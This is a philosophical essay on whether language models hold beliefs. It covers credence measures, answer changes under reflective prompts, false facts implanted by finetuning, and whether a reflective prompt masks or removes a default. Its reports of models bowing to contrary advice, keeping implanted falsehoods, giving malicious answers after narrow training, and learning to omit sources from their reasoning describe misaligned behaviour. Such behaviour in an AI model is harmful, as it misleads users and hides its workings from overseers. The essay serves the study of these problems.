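Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection. The basic idea is to ask "Is it the case that p?" and look at the probability that the model gives to "yes" as the next token. Since a model can agree in other words, they add up the probabilities of every form of assent, such as "yeah" or "indeed", to get as(p). They do the same for every form of dissent to get ds(p). The model's credence in p is then

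cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Dividing by the sum removes replies that neither agree nor disagree. Hofweber and colleagues also leave out phrases such as "I am quite sure that", because a model's comments on its own confidence should match its credence and shouldn't help define it. For practical purposes, they suggest counting only "yes" and "no".

Suppose someone shows the surgeon model its sentence and asks, "Is it the case that the surgeon is a man?" The model gives a total probability of 0.06 to forms of assent, 0.14 to forms of dissent, and 0.80 to replies like "The sentence doesn't say." The formula gives a credence of 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, so the model would count as thinking that the surgeon is probably not a man. Nothing else in its behaviour suggests this. The formula excludes the most common kind of reply, which looks like suspended judgement. The measure is more plausible for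 questions that a model nearly always answers with a plain yes or no.

The definition doesn't guarantee that the numbers fit together. Suppose the model's credence that the surgeon is a man is 0.30, and its credence that the surgeon is not a man, from a separate question, is 0.40. These should add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues use a result by the philosopher James Joyce to explain what is wrong with such credences. We can measure inaccuracy by squaring the distance of each credence from the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and adding the squares:

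| Credences (man, not a man) | Inaccuracy if the surgeon is a man | Inaccuracy if not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 0.45, 0.55 | 0.605 | 0.405 |

The second pair is closer to the truth in both cases. Joyce proved that credences that break the laws of probability always have a rival like this, so anyone who aims at the truth has a reason to avoid such credences. Hofweber and colleagues apply this to models trained for truthfulness but not to models that only predict text. People write texts that contradict each other, so a model that learned to predict them well may give contradictory answers without failing at its task. A model trained in both ways is under pressure from both standards, which makes its incoherent answers hard to interpret.

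The Minimal Assent Connection and the default are both based on token probabilities. The model gives "he" a probability of 0.80 in one text and "yes" a much lower one in another, and it computes both in the same way. We can still distinguish assent from a default by how the answer depends on evidence, reasons and the rest of what the speaker says. We distinguish a person's considered answer from a slip of the tongue in this way, even though the same speech mechanism produces both. A "no" that changes when the evidence changes, and that the model can defend and then act on, differs from a habitual "no" even if both are single tokens with the same probability.

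Hofweber and colleagues limit their measure to what they call revealed belief, because the measure would fail for a model that could lie. Even an honest answer needs interpreting. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, notes that if people produced outputs like a chatbot's, we would assume they wanted to give cooperative responses and believed that their words did so. He asks whether the same is true of language models. If the only belief behind the surgeon model's "no" is that "no" is a cooperative response, the model may have no view about the surgeon.

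### Accepting first and rejecting afterwards

The argument from reflection relies on Descartes's view that people first consider a proposition and then accept or reject it. Spinoza held that understanding a proposition already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it is a separate step. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert revived Spinoza's view in *How Mental Systems Believe* (1991). If he is right, tired or distracted people should tend to keep believing things they would otherwise have rejected.

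In one experiment, Gilbert and his colleagues showed people statements about the meanings of words in an unfamiliar language, such as "A monishna is a star". After each statement, a signal showed whether it was true or false, and sometimes a tone interrupted them with another task. The interruptions made people more likely to later remember false statements as true, but no more likely to remember true statements as false. In another experiment, people read crime reports in which coloured text marked some statements as false. Distracted readers recommended prison terms nearly twice as long when the false statements made the crime sound worse as when they made it sound milder. The false statements made much less difference to readers who weren't distracted.

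*Believe It or Not* (Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov, 2005) suggests that the effect depends on how informative a statement is when false. Learning that "A monishna is a star" is false tells people very little, so they may have nothing useful to store, but learning that someone doesn't own a television tells them something about that person. When false statements were informative in this way, interrupting people didn't make them remember the statements as true. The earlier results may therefore reflect what people find worth remembering more than a general tendency to believe first.

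Eric Mandelbaum's *Thinking Is Believing* (2014) defends a strong version of Spinoza's view, on which people believe every proposition they entertain, whatever its source. This conflicts with Sperber, who thinks that people can keep a thought in quotation marks and never add it to their data-base. Mandelbaum's view would support counting the surgeon default as a belief. If the model entertains the proposition that the surgeon is a man when it writes "he", it believes that proposition, and its "no" in another conversation is a later rejection that leaves the first belief in place. But the model would also believe that the surgeon is a woman whenever it entertained that proposition. A belief formed so easily might not last to the next sentence, so it wouldn't explain why the model keeps writing "he".

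It is also unclear what would count as effort in a language model. A model that answers in one word runs the same number of layers to produce "no" as to produce "yes", so denial takes no extra computation. The order of processing inside the network could still fit Spinoza's view. Researchers could test this by training a probe for each layer and reading it while the model processes the question about the surgeon. If the early layers represented the surgeon as a man and only later layers reversed this, the model would be accepting first and rejecting afterwards. To rule out mere association, researchers would have to find the same order with false statements that fit no stereotype.

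## How a model's answers change when it is asked to reflect

So far we have treated the surgeon model's "no" as its answer on reflection. It gave that answer to one plain question in a fresh conversation. A user can prompt reflection in many other ways, such as asking the model to reason before it answers, to review an answer it has already given, or to defend that answer against an objection. These requests can change the same answer for different reasons, and only some of those reasons are evidence of what the model held beforehand.

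### Five kinds of reflective prompt

| Request | How it might go in the surgeon case | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | "Think it through before you fill the gap." | Text that the model writes for itself |
| Neutral review | "Here is your sentence. Please give a final version." | A second chance |
| Contrary advice | "A colleague says the surgeon is a woman." | A rival answer and some pressure to accept it |
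| Distrust of training | "You may have learned something false. Answer from first principles." | A reason to doubt whatever comes first |
| Criticism of a text | "What is wrong with this paragraph?" | A hint that something is wrong |

A neutral request to review the answer adds the least to the original question. The other requests give the model something else to respond to, and some hint at an answer. "Are you sure?" is not fully neutral, because people mostly ask it when they suspect a mistake. A model that has learned from their conversations may treat it as a polite contradiction.

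### Three readings of a changed answer

Suppose a user asks whether Rome or New York is further north. The model answers New York, the user asks it to reconsider, and it changes its answer to Rome, which is correct. The model may have revised its answer for a reason, for instance by recalling and comparing the two latitudes. Or it may have recovered something it already held, if its weights made Rome the more likely answer all along and the first answer was an unlucky sample. It may also have complied with pressure, by taking the request as a sign that the user disliked "New York" and switching to the only other option.

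Counting corrections doesn't show which of these happened. Imagine a model that answers 100 two-option questions and gets 70 right. A user then challenges every answer, and the model changes 20 right answers to wrong ones and 10 wrong answers to right ones, leaving 60 right. Despite the ten corrections, the challenge hardly helped the model tell which answers were wrong. It changed 29% of its right answers (20 of 70) and 33% of its wrong ones (10 of 30). If it had flipped 30 answers at random, we would expect about 21 of them to have been right and 9 wrong.

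Some of the 30 changes would have happened without the challenge, since sampling can produce a different answer each time. Researchers can estimate how many by repeating the questions neutrally. If 12 answers change then, the challenge accounts for roughly 18 of the 30.

The best control for compliance is to challenge a model's correct answers as confidently as its wrong ones. A model that revises for reasons should change its answer far more often after a good objection than after an equally confident bad one. The imaginary user challenged both right and wrong answers, and the model changed them at nearly the same rate, which suggests it was complying.

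Recovery is harder to distinguish from revision, because both can turn wrong answers into right ones. If the model recovered an answer it already held, that answer should also appear without a reflective prompt, for example when someone rewords the question or sets a task that depends on the answer. If the model revised its answer because of a particular consideration, removing that consideration should undo the change.

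We could try the compliance control on the surgeon model. After the model answers no, the user replies, "Surely it does follow," and gives no reason. If the model switches to yes, its answers to this question depend heavily on what the user seems to want, and its original "no" may have too.

### Contrary advice and confidence

Early tests of self-correction were discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after trying. *Are You Sure?* (Laban et al., 2023) found that challenging models' answers often made them switch, as in the invented example, and lowered their overall accuracy. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies.

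In a later experiment, reported in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) included the neutral control and also measured the model's confidence before anyone contradicted it. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. They asked it which of two latitudes was correct for a city and recorded the probability it gave to its choice. To use these probabilities as a measure of confidence, they rescaled them to match how often the model was right.

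A second message then passed on an answer supposedly from another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers had made up this adviser, and its answer either agreed with Gemma's, contradicted it, or was hidden. They also either showed Gemma its own first answer or replaced that answer with "xx".

When Gemma saw neither its first answer nor any advice, its final choice still differed from its first in about 12% of cases, calculated from the paper's averages. When it saw contrary advice but still not its own answer, the rate rose to 85%, so most of those changes were due to the advice rather than chance.

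Some switching is reasonable, since an accurate adviser is worth listening to. Suppose the model has confidence p in its answer, and an adviser with accuracy a gives the other one. By Bayes' theorem, the model's confidence in its original answer should become

p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a).

This is above one half exactly when p is greater than a, so an ideal reasoner keeps its answer whenever it is more confident than the adviser is accurate. Someone with a confidence of 0.90 who hears the opposite from a 60% accurate adviser should drop to about 0.86 and keep the answer. Kumaran and colleagues measured the confidence at which Gemma, with its own answer hidden, switched half the time:

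| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Where an ideal reasoner would switch half the time | Where Gemma did |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma's behaviour changed abruptly around each of these points. The model nearly always gave up its answer below the point and mostly kept it above.

The first row is the most telling because the adviser was right only half the time, which is no better than a coin flip on a question with two options. Although the prompt included this fact, Gemma tended to switch unless its confidence was above 0.77. That looks like compliance, because the advice gave it no reason to switch. But Gemma also resisted more when it was more confident and gave way more when the adviser was described as more accurate, as a reasonable person would. It seems to have changed its answers partly for reasons and partly because it overreacted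 to being contradicted. Across all accuracies, contrary advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' theorem allows, while agreement moved it only about 1.1 times as far. Kumaran and colleagues take this asymmetry as evidence against explaining the changes simply as flattery, because they would expect flattery to exaggerate both effects.

Gemma changed its answer much less often when it could see its own first answer. Contrary advice then changed 39% of its answers, compared with 85% when it couldn't see the first answer, and without advice it never switched. Gemma wasn't merely copying what it saw, because in a separate task, where it had to pick the even number from a pair and the researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one, it changed the displayed answer about 75% of the time. When the researchers said that the displayed answer came from a different model, showing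 it made no significant difference to how often Gemma switched.

GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before answering, also tended to stick to answers they could see. The evidence for o1-preview is more limited because the researchers gave it only 150 questions per condition and had no access to its probabilities.

The 99 denials in the surgeon case came from fresh conversations, in which the model had not written "he". If Gemma's behaviour carries over from latitudes to pronouns, a model questioned just after writing "he" might defend the pronoun more often. That would partly reflect a tendency to defend its own text rather than a view about surgeons.

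### False facts that researchers implanted

Nobody knows exactly how a model acquired an ordinary default or what else the model holds on the matter. Researchers can avoid this problem by implanting a default themselves. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and measured how deeply each one took hold.

The facts fell into four classes by plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Others contradicted news that the model could have learned in training, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. "Subtle" falsehoods sounded plausible but contradicted technical knowledge, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing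 methane. "Egregious" ones contradicted basic science or history, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law. For each fact, the researchers wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true.

They compared three ways of implanting a fact:

- They put it in the prompt. Another model wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions, and the researchers used the most effective one.
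- They edited the weights directly with a method called AlphaEdit, which replaces one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes.
- They trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents that treated the fact as true, including news articles and textbook passages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. This is called synthetic document finetuning.

The tests of generality measured whether the model used the fact when nobody mentioned it. For the false cake temperature, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompting and document training both did well, though less so with egregious facts in practical tasks. Direct editing mostly failed. Facts from the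 English training documents also shaped answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Stich would not call facts that are used this widely inferentially isolated.

The two successful methods produced different results when the model was asked to reflect. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had recently been trained on something false and should answer by common sense and first principles. In others, they asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the false fact, or had Claude argue against the fact over four turns. The model often abandoned facts it had been given in a prompt, but it kept most of those it had been trained on and sometimes tried to convince Claude that Claude was mistaken.

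One of the false facts was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, when in fact they rejected it. After the warning about false training, the prompted model correctly answered that the amendment had failed, although nobody had trained it on anything false. The document-trained model answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%.

When warned, the prompted model seems to have recovered an answer it already had, since the same weights give the true answer without the persuasive prompt. Slocum and colleagues also instructed a model to pretend that the false facts were true. It also kept to the false facts well on ordinary questions but poorly when asked to scrutinise its answers. When a false answer would have caused real harm, it gave one much less often than the document-trained model did, at least for subtle falsehoods and events the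 training data covered. This counts against the idea that the document-trained model was only pretending.

An answer isn't reasonable just because the model keeps it when challenged. The implanted facts were false, and the model kept them partly by explaining objections away, often with vague remarks about the need for a "nuanced understanding". These tests measure how firmly a fact is fixed, which is different from how well the model weighs evidence.

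Evidence changed the document-trained model's answers much more readily than argument did. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts, the model gave the false answer far less often. Slocum and colleagues also gave a model without the document training search results that supported the falsehood, and for most classes of fact it moved towards the false answer about as strongly. Authoritative text in the context can therefore shift a model towards truth or falsehood. This can be reasonable, since people also revise their views when a source they trust contradicts them, but the shift by itself is poor evidence that the model had held the truth all along.

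The judge's scoring limits what we can learn from these results about defaults like the surgeon model's. Slocum and colleagues discarded ambiguous answers because they wanted to know which of two rival facts the model favoured. A reply such as "the sentence doesn't say" supports neither fact, so this method would discard the surgeon model's most characteristic answer on reflection.

The tests of internal representation used probes, as in the studies of truth discussed earlier. Ordinary probes, trained on general knowledge, mostly classed both prompted and document-trained falsehoods as true, except for the egregious ones. In a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model. They trained new probes to separate true from false across these and 20 other subjects, always testing on a subject left out of the training. These probes identified most of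 the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the document-trained falsehoods about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

A probe may pick out a fact without detecting disbelief. The invented documents used words for surprise more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have picked up traces of that. Slocum and colleagues included true implanted facts to make it harder for a probe to succeed just by recognising artificial training, but they don't claim to have ruled out every such clue.

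In a further experiment, the researchers added a warning to every training document that its contents were false. When asked about such documents, the model easily recognised them as untrustworthy, but training on them still implanted all but the egregious false facts. So a model can acquire a default from text that it would reject if asked about it. The surgeon model could likewise have acquired its "he" from stories with mostly male surgeons, whether or not it would endorse those stories as evidence.

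### The inverse-cube case

A model trained on one of the egregiously false facts showed a conflict much like the surgeon model's. Its training documents said that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, so that doubling the distance between two objects would cut the force between them to an eighth instead of the correct quarter. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that made the same claim, it correctly identified the claim as false.

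The model used this default in its calculations, so the default was more than a link between words. Training on the false law also affected the model's answers on more distant topics, such as the chance of finding planets around other stars. Yet the model gave the correct verdict when it was merely asked for criticism.

Recovery fits this case well, because Llama had learned ordinary physics long before the researchers trained it on the false law, and later training need not erase earlier learning. The results for egregious facts in general also suggest recovery. When Slocum and colleagues showed models full accounts of the true and false versions side by side, the models often favored the true version if the falsehood was egregious, even after training on documents that asserted it.

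The gravity model may still have been complying, because the request implied that the text contained an error, and the law of gravity was the obvious place to look. The Kansas case gives some reason to doubt that explanation. When the researchers asked a document-trained model what was false in a text they attributed to another model, it raised only a muddled doubt about whether a six-week abortion ban was still blocked, then repeated that the amendment had passed. So a request to find an error doesn't always make a model reject its implanted fact. A more direct control would be to give the gravity model a text with the correct inverse-square law and ask what is false in it. If it rejected that law too, its criticism of the inverse-cube text would be weak evidence of what it held to be true.

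A model's judgement of an answer can also depend on who the prompt says wrote it, even when the evidence for the answer is the same. In a related test, Slocum and colleagues had models criticise answers that contained the implanted facts. In some cases, models found the falsehood more often when told that another model had written the answer than when told that they had written it. Gemma's tendency to stick with its first answer likewise disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model.

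The conflicts in the gravity model and the surgeon model may have different causes. Researchers gave the gravity model a false law on top of a true one, so it had two incompatible answers to the same question. The surgeon model may have only one relevant piece of information, that most surgeons in its training texts were men, and may use it to choose a pronoun but not to answer a question about what follows. If so, it might answer "no" without recovering an opposing fact, because it had none to recover.

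### False facts in the prompt

Slocum and colleagues found that stating a falsehood in a model's prompt implants the falsehood only superficially. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked whether training could change this. They generated documents about thousands of false facts and put the relevant fact in a labelled tag before each document. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to write the document that followed each tag. They wanted a single model that would treat any new fact in the tag as something it already knew.

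Their measure of belief required more than agreement. A response counted only if the model acted on the fact and did not cite the prompt as its source in either its answer or its written reasoning. This helps separate belief from following an instruction, since a person who says "according to the sheet you gave me" hasn't vouched for the sheet's contents.

By this measure, the original model almost never believed a prompted fact, though it often went along with one. Its rate on simple questions was 0.09. After training on 100 facts, the rate for facts not seen in training was 0.65, and after training on 10,000 it was 0.86. In one example, the tag stated that Apple was founded in 1995 by Bill Gates. When asked how old the company was, the trained model reasoned that it remembered the founding date and answered 28, taking the current year to be 2023.

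Sutradhar and Roger used a "Jacobian lens", which translates the activations in a middle layer into the words they make more likely. They counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared. In the original model, a false fact in the tag produced such words far more often than an empty prompt did, but in the trained model it produced them about as often as a true fact did.

The results for the original model confirm that prompting alone tends to produce compliance. They also suggest that an ordinary truth probe may miss doubt that another method detects. Slocum and colleagues' ordinary probes mostly classified prompted falsehoods as true, while the Jacobian lens showed signs that the original Qwen model registered them as false. The two studies used different models and prompts, so their results don't strictly conflict, and the stricter probes in the earlier study also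 distinguished most prompted falsehoods from truths.

Sutradhar and Roger also show that a prompted fact need not be shallow, because training can make a model treat new facts in its prompt much more like knowledge. These facts still held up less well under pressure than facts implanted by training a separate model on each one. In one test, the user asked about the fact, replied that reliable sources contradicted it, and then claimed to have found the opposite in authoritative references. The model trained to use prompted facts this way kept affirming the fact more often than the original model did, but less often than models trained on that particular fact. In one transcript, it still claimed that reputable sources confirmed a false account of Netflix's founding.

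The effect also varied between models. After similar training, Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, acted on the prompted fact about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that it was mostly following the tag. They expect belief to be harder to install in more capable models, which have more knowledge and may be better at detecting a conflict. But Slocum and colleagues found that document training worked as well or better in larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The two methods may well differ here because a fact in the prompt, unlike one in the weights, has a visible source that the model can cite.

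### Longer reasoning, and whether it drives the answer

Slocum and colleagues tested whether reflection had failed to dislodge implanted facts only because it was too brief. They used Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason before it answers, with six implanted facts. They asked it for up to 30 steps of thinking, for increasingly rigorous analysis, or to think aloud as if for a set time, from five seconds to a full working day. They also forced it to use exact amounts of reasoning text. In every version, they told the model to look for contradictions and question the reliability of its knowledge.

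Asking the model to reflect did not consistently reduce its reliance on the implanted facts. It switched between the true and false answers during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. It usually switched from false to true when the implanted fact was egregious, but from true to false when the fact was more plausible. In one trace about cakes, Qwen acknowledged that 350°F was common advice and then settled on the false 450°F.

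The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens, which is short for a current reasoning model, because the model mostly repeated itself beyond that point. They also suggest that existing training does little to reward models for questioning what they firmly hold, so models trained to do so might behave differently. Apsel and Jones found that reasoning does change some defaults in Claude Opus 4.1. Claude's stereotypes may have been easier to dislodge because its training also taught it to avoid them, whereas no known part of Qwen's training taught it to distrust the implanted facts.

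More reasoning can also lead a model away from a right answer. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) describes a method that interrupts a model's reasoning at several points, has the model finish from each one, and takes the most common answer. On problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, this improved accuracy over the model's usual final answer by up to 13% for the 2024 problems and up to 10% for the 2025 problems. Part of the gain may come from pooling many answers, which tends to cancel out chance errors. Still, a model's final answer isn't always the one that most of its reasoning supports.

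All three readings of a changed answer become harder to test if the written reasoning doesn't cause the answer. A model might settle on "no" early and then write a justification that doesn't affect the answer. Researchers can't rule this out by reading the reasoning, so they have to change it and see whether the answer changes. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues that this requires resampling, or generating many continuations from the same point, and it uses repeated resampling to measure how resilient individual sentences are.

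The surgeon case shows why deleting a sentence once may not be enough. Suppose the model's reasoning contains the sentence "The text never gives the surgeon's sex," followed by the answer no. A researcher deletes the sentence and lets the model continue 100 times, and it still answers no 99 times. The sentence may have had no effect, or the model may have made the same point in other words a few lines later, and that restatement could have led to the answer. The researcher has to keep removing the point and resampling until it stays out, and only then compare the answers. If "no" becomes much rarer, the model's answer depended on that reason, as revision for reasons requires.

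Reasoning text can influence what follows: Smolin and Wilder found that different branches of reasoning shift the probabilities a model states. But the text may still omit some of what produced the answer. Sutradhar and Roger trained some of their models further, rewarding them for acting on the prompted fact and never naming the prompt as its source, even in their reasoning. The models then cited the prompt less often, but Sutradhar and Roger point out that this training could have taught them to stop mentioning the prompt without making them believe the fact any more than before.

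## What happens to a disposition when reflection overrides it

Suppose a researcher puts the reflective prompt "Don't assume anything the text leaves open" before the surgeon sentence. With the prompt, the model writes "he" in 10 of 100 conversations. In the next 100 conversations, without the prompt, it writes "he" 80 times, as before. The prompt kept the default from showing, but it could have done so in more than one way. Philosophers have distinguished these ways for ordinary objects, and their distinctions apply fairly well to models.

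### Finks, masks and mimics

In *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994), C. B. Martin attacked the simple definition, which equates a disposition with what a thing would do in certain conditions. His counterexample was a device called an electro-fink, which in one version is attached to a live wire and cuts the current the instant anything touches the wire. The untouched wire is live, so it is disposed to give a shock, but nobody who touched it would get one. A disposition is finkish if the conditions that should trigger it also remove it.

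A disposition can also be present without showing. Alexander Bird's example in *Dispositions and Antidotes* (1998) is a person who swallows a lethal dose of poison and then takes the antidote. The poison is still disposed to kill, but the antidote interrupts the process that would have caused death. Mark Johnston had earlier called this kind of interference masking, and a standard example is a fragile glass whose packing keeps it from breaking when struck.

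In other cases an object only appears to have the disposition. David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man who hates styrofoam hears the sound, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up in pieces if struck, but it only mimics fragility, because it doesn't break in the way fragile things do.

A reflective prompt changes the context but not the weights, which are the lasting basis of the surgeon default, much as the current is the basis of the wire's disposition to shock. The prompt therefore can't remove the default from the trained model. We would expect the return to 80 in the next conversations if the prompt had only masked the default.

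A default should show only when nothing prompts reconsideration, so strictly speaking, a reflective prompt removes one of the default's triggering conditions rather than masking it. Similarly, keeping salt dry doesn't mask its solubility. The prompt does mask a broader disposition to treat surgeons as men whether or not anyone has urged caution. This broader disposition is more interesting here because it looks more like a belief.

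A model can also appear to have a default that it lacks. If it has a hidden instruction to imitate a 1950s hospital novel, it may write "he" for surgeons even if it otherwise has no such tendency. OLMo-2-1B preferred "he" for every occupation, so it would seem to have a view about surgeons specifically if it were tested on surgeons but not on nurses.

### Telling removal from masking

Further training changes the weights, so it can weaken or remove a default. But it can also hide the default without removing it. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that a simple add-on trained on top of a model can learn to add one fixed vector to the model's activations at every step. A model that stopped writing "he" because of such an add-on might still process "surgeon" exactly as before, with the added vector counteracting the default.

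Randolph Clarke argues that something inside an object can mask the object's own disposition, and Sungho Choi disagrees. If Choi is right, the model with the add-on has lost the default, even if someone could easily restore it by removing the add-on. How easily the default can be restored matters more for predicting the model's behavior after its next update than whether it counts as lost or masked.

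Studies of "emergent misalignment" suggest that training often leaves old tendencies in place. Researchers trained models on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, and the models began giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. In one study, a model that had learned to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files also said it would invite Hitler to dinner. Beckmann and Butlin argue that training on code can't plausibly have created those answers, so the weights must already have contained what was needed to produce them. If so, the earlier training that turned these models into helpful assistants made such answers rare but didn't remove their basis.

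Several tests can help distinguish removal from masking in the surgeon case:

| Test | Result that suggests masking | Result that suggests removal |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversations without the reflective prompt | "He" returns to about 80 in 100 | "He" stays near the control rate |
| Reworded inputs after further training, such as "the doctor who performed the operation" or a French version | "He" is common again in some versions | "He" stays near the control rate in all of them |
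| A little more training on unrelated text | "He" returns quickly | "He" doesn't return |

The first test is enough when a prompt overrides the default, because nothing from the prompt carries over to a fresh conversation. It isn't enough after further training, because the new weights, and any mask inside them, are present in every conversation. Rewording helps because a mask may cover only the kinds of sentence included in the training. The last test relies on the idea that a tendency should be easier to restore, if its basis survives, than to create from scratch. It needs a comparison model that never had the default, to check whether the unrelated text could teach the default by itself.

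Running the control sentence from earlier under the reflective prompt gives a further test of whether the default still affects the output. Without the prompt, the model writes "he" for "surgeon" 80 times in 100 (odds of 4 to 1) and for "person" 50 times in 100 (odds of 1 to 1). With the prompt, it writes "he" for "surgeon" 10 times in 100 (odds of 1 to 9), so the prompt divides the odds by 36. If the prompt pushes against "he" equally in all sentences, it should also divide the odds for "person" by 36. "He" would then appear for "person" about 3 times in 100, and the default would still be having an effect, because the odds for "surgeon" would still be four times as high. If "he" also appears for "person" 10 times in 100, the word "surgeon" no longer makes a difference in these conversations. Distinguishing 3 in 100 from 10 in 100 reliably would take several hundred samples of each sentence,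 or access to the model's scores.

### Models, conversations and threads

If "surgeon" no longer makes a difference under the prompt, the default seems to be gone from those conversations, although the trained model still has it. Whether the prompt masks the default or removes it depends on the bearer, the thing to which we attribute the disposition or belief. The prompt is outside the trained model's weights, as packing is outside a glass, so it masks the model's default. But a conversation consists of the weights working on a particular context, which includes the prompt, so the prompt can remove the default from the conversation.

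David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, not to abstract models or hardware. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" to these entities. A system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret it, from its behaviour, as believing p, whether or not it really believes anything. Like Schwitzgebel's belief*, the term lets people discuss what a model takes to be true without settling what belief is. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this approach concentrates on the mechanics of the interaction and gives no account of experience. That is a serious gap for someone who thinks belief requires consciousness, but it matters less for deciding how to classify a disposition.

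Chalmers considers four candidates. Beckmann and Butlin explain that he rejects the model itself for three reasons. It is an abstract function that might never run on any machine, it doesn't change during a conversation as the thing we talk to seems to, and its behavior varies too much across contexts to fit a single character. A physical instance, a piece of hardware running the model, is no better a candidate, because servers in New York, Texas and California may each handle part of one conversation, and one chip may handle many conversations at once.

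This leaves the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, regardless of which machines run it. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares it to an online shopping cart. Many machines around the world maintain the cart, but it is a real thing that a customer can fill and return to. Chalmers prefers a slightly different candidate, the thread, because a service may switch models partway through a conversation. A thread is a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

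Switching models mid-conversation affects whether the surgeon case counts as an override. Suppose a fast model writes "he", and the service then passes the user's follow-up question to a slower reasoning model, which writes that the text doesn't give the surgeon's sex. On the thread view, one entity had a default and overrode it. On the virtual instance view, the two replies came from different entities, so neither overrode its own default.

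Beckmann and Butlin favour the virtual instance over the thread because of how a model keeps track of a conversation. As it processes each token, it stores vectors that it can use when processing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 of these links to earlier tokens. The stored vectors can carry something like a plan. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude had written the first word of the line. A different model that took over halfway would receive only the text, so it would have to compute its own vectors and might plan a different rhyme.

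They use the same facts against Jonathan Birch, who thinks that only the transcript and the weights persist through a conversation, and that these are too little to make up a lasting subject. The stored vectors carry much more than the transcript. But a model can rebuild nearly the same vectors from the transcript alone, as it normally does when a conversation moves to another server, so a defender of Birch could say that the continuity still depends on the text.

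Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reach a similar answer from interpretationism. As Beckmann and Butlin describe their view, we should look for the entity whose behaviour we can predict by attributing to it a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system more finely than we need to. An instance can pass this test, though the whole model fails it. The instance desires to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to achieve whatever goals the prompt gives it. Goldstein also suggested, in a comment on the pauldfr newsletter, that much talk of personas comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs for the whole model.

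On this approach, the instance that has read "Don't assume anything the text leaves open" is a different subject from the instance that hasn't. We predict the first instance better by supposing that it has no view about the surgeon's sex, so the default isn't a hidden belief in that instance. The return to 80 per cent in the next conversation is evidence about other instances. The approach has the drawback noted earlier, that the 80 per cent tendency all instances share isn't a belief of any of them, although it is the most stable thing in the case.

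### What changes inside a conversation

The idea that a default can disappear for one conversation would be more convincing if something inside the model changed as well as its words. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for such changes, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe on yes/no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The probe gives a score φ to each combination of a question q and an answer, and a higher score means that the model represents the answer as more factual. They then added up the differences between the scores of the factual answer a⁺ and the non-factual answer a⁻:

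margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)].

The margin is positive if the probe separates the answers correctly overall and negative if it reverses them.

In their first test, a user told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of each real answer. After a few exchanges, the margin turned negative. The original probe might have been tracking which answer was expected rather than which was true, so the researchers trained a new one with opposite-day examples included. The new probe had to pick out the factual answer whether or not it was opposite day.

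Even the new probe reversed in some conversations. The researchers replayed a conversation in which a model comes to describe itself as conscious, and another in which it talks about the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin became negative on questions related to these topics, such as "Do you experience qualia?", but stayed roughly the same on general science questions. Gemma hadn't written either conversation, but a similar one it took part in had much the same effect. A science fiction story had a much weaker effect when the prompt clearly presented it as a story.

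These results make it plausible that a reflective prompt could change how a model represents the surgeon, and not only which pronoun it outputs. But Lampinen and colleagues studied long, rather dramatic conversations, and a single line of advice may have less effect. The probe's direction may also have stopped representing factuality partway through a conversation, in which case a reversed margin doesn't show that the model now represents falsehoods as true. The researchers warn against assuming that a direction keeps the same meaning throughout a conversation.

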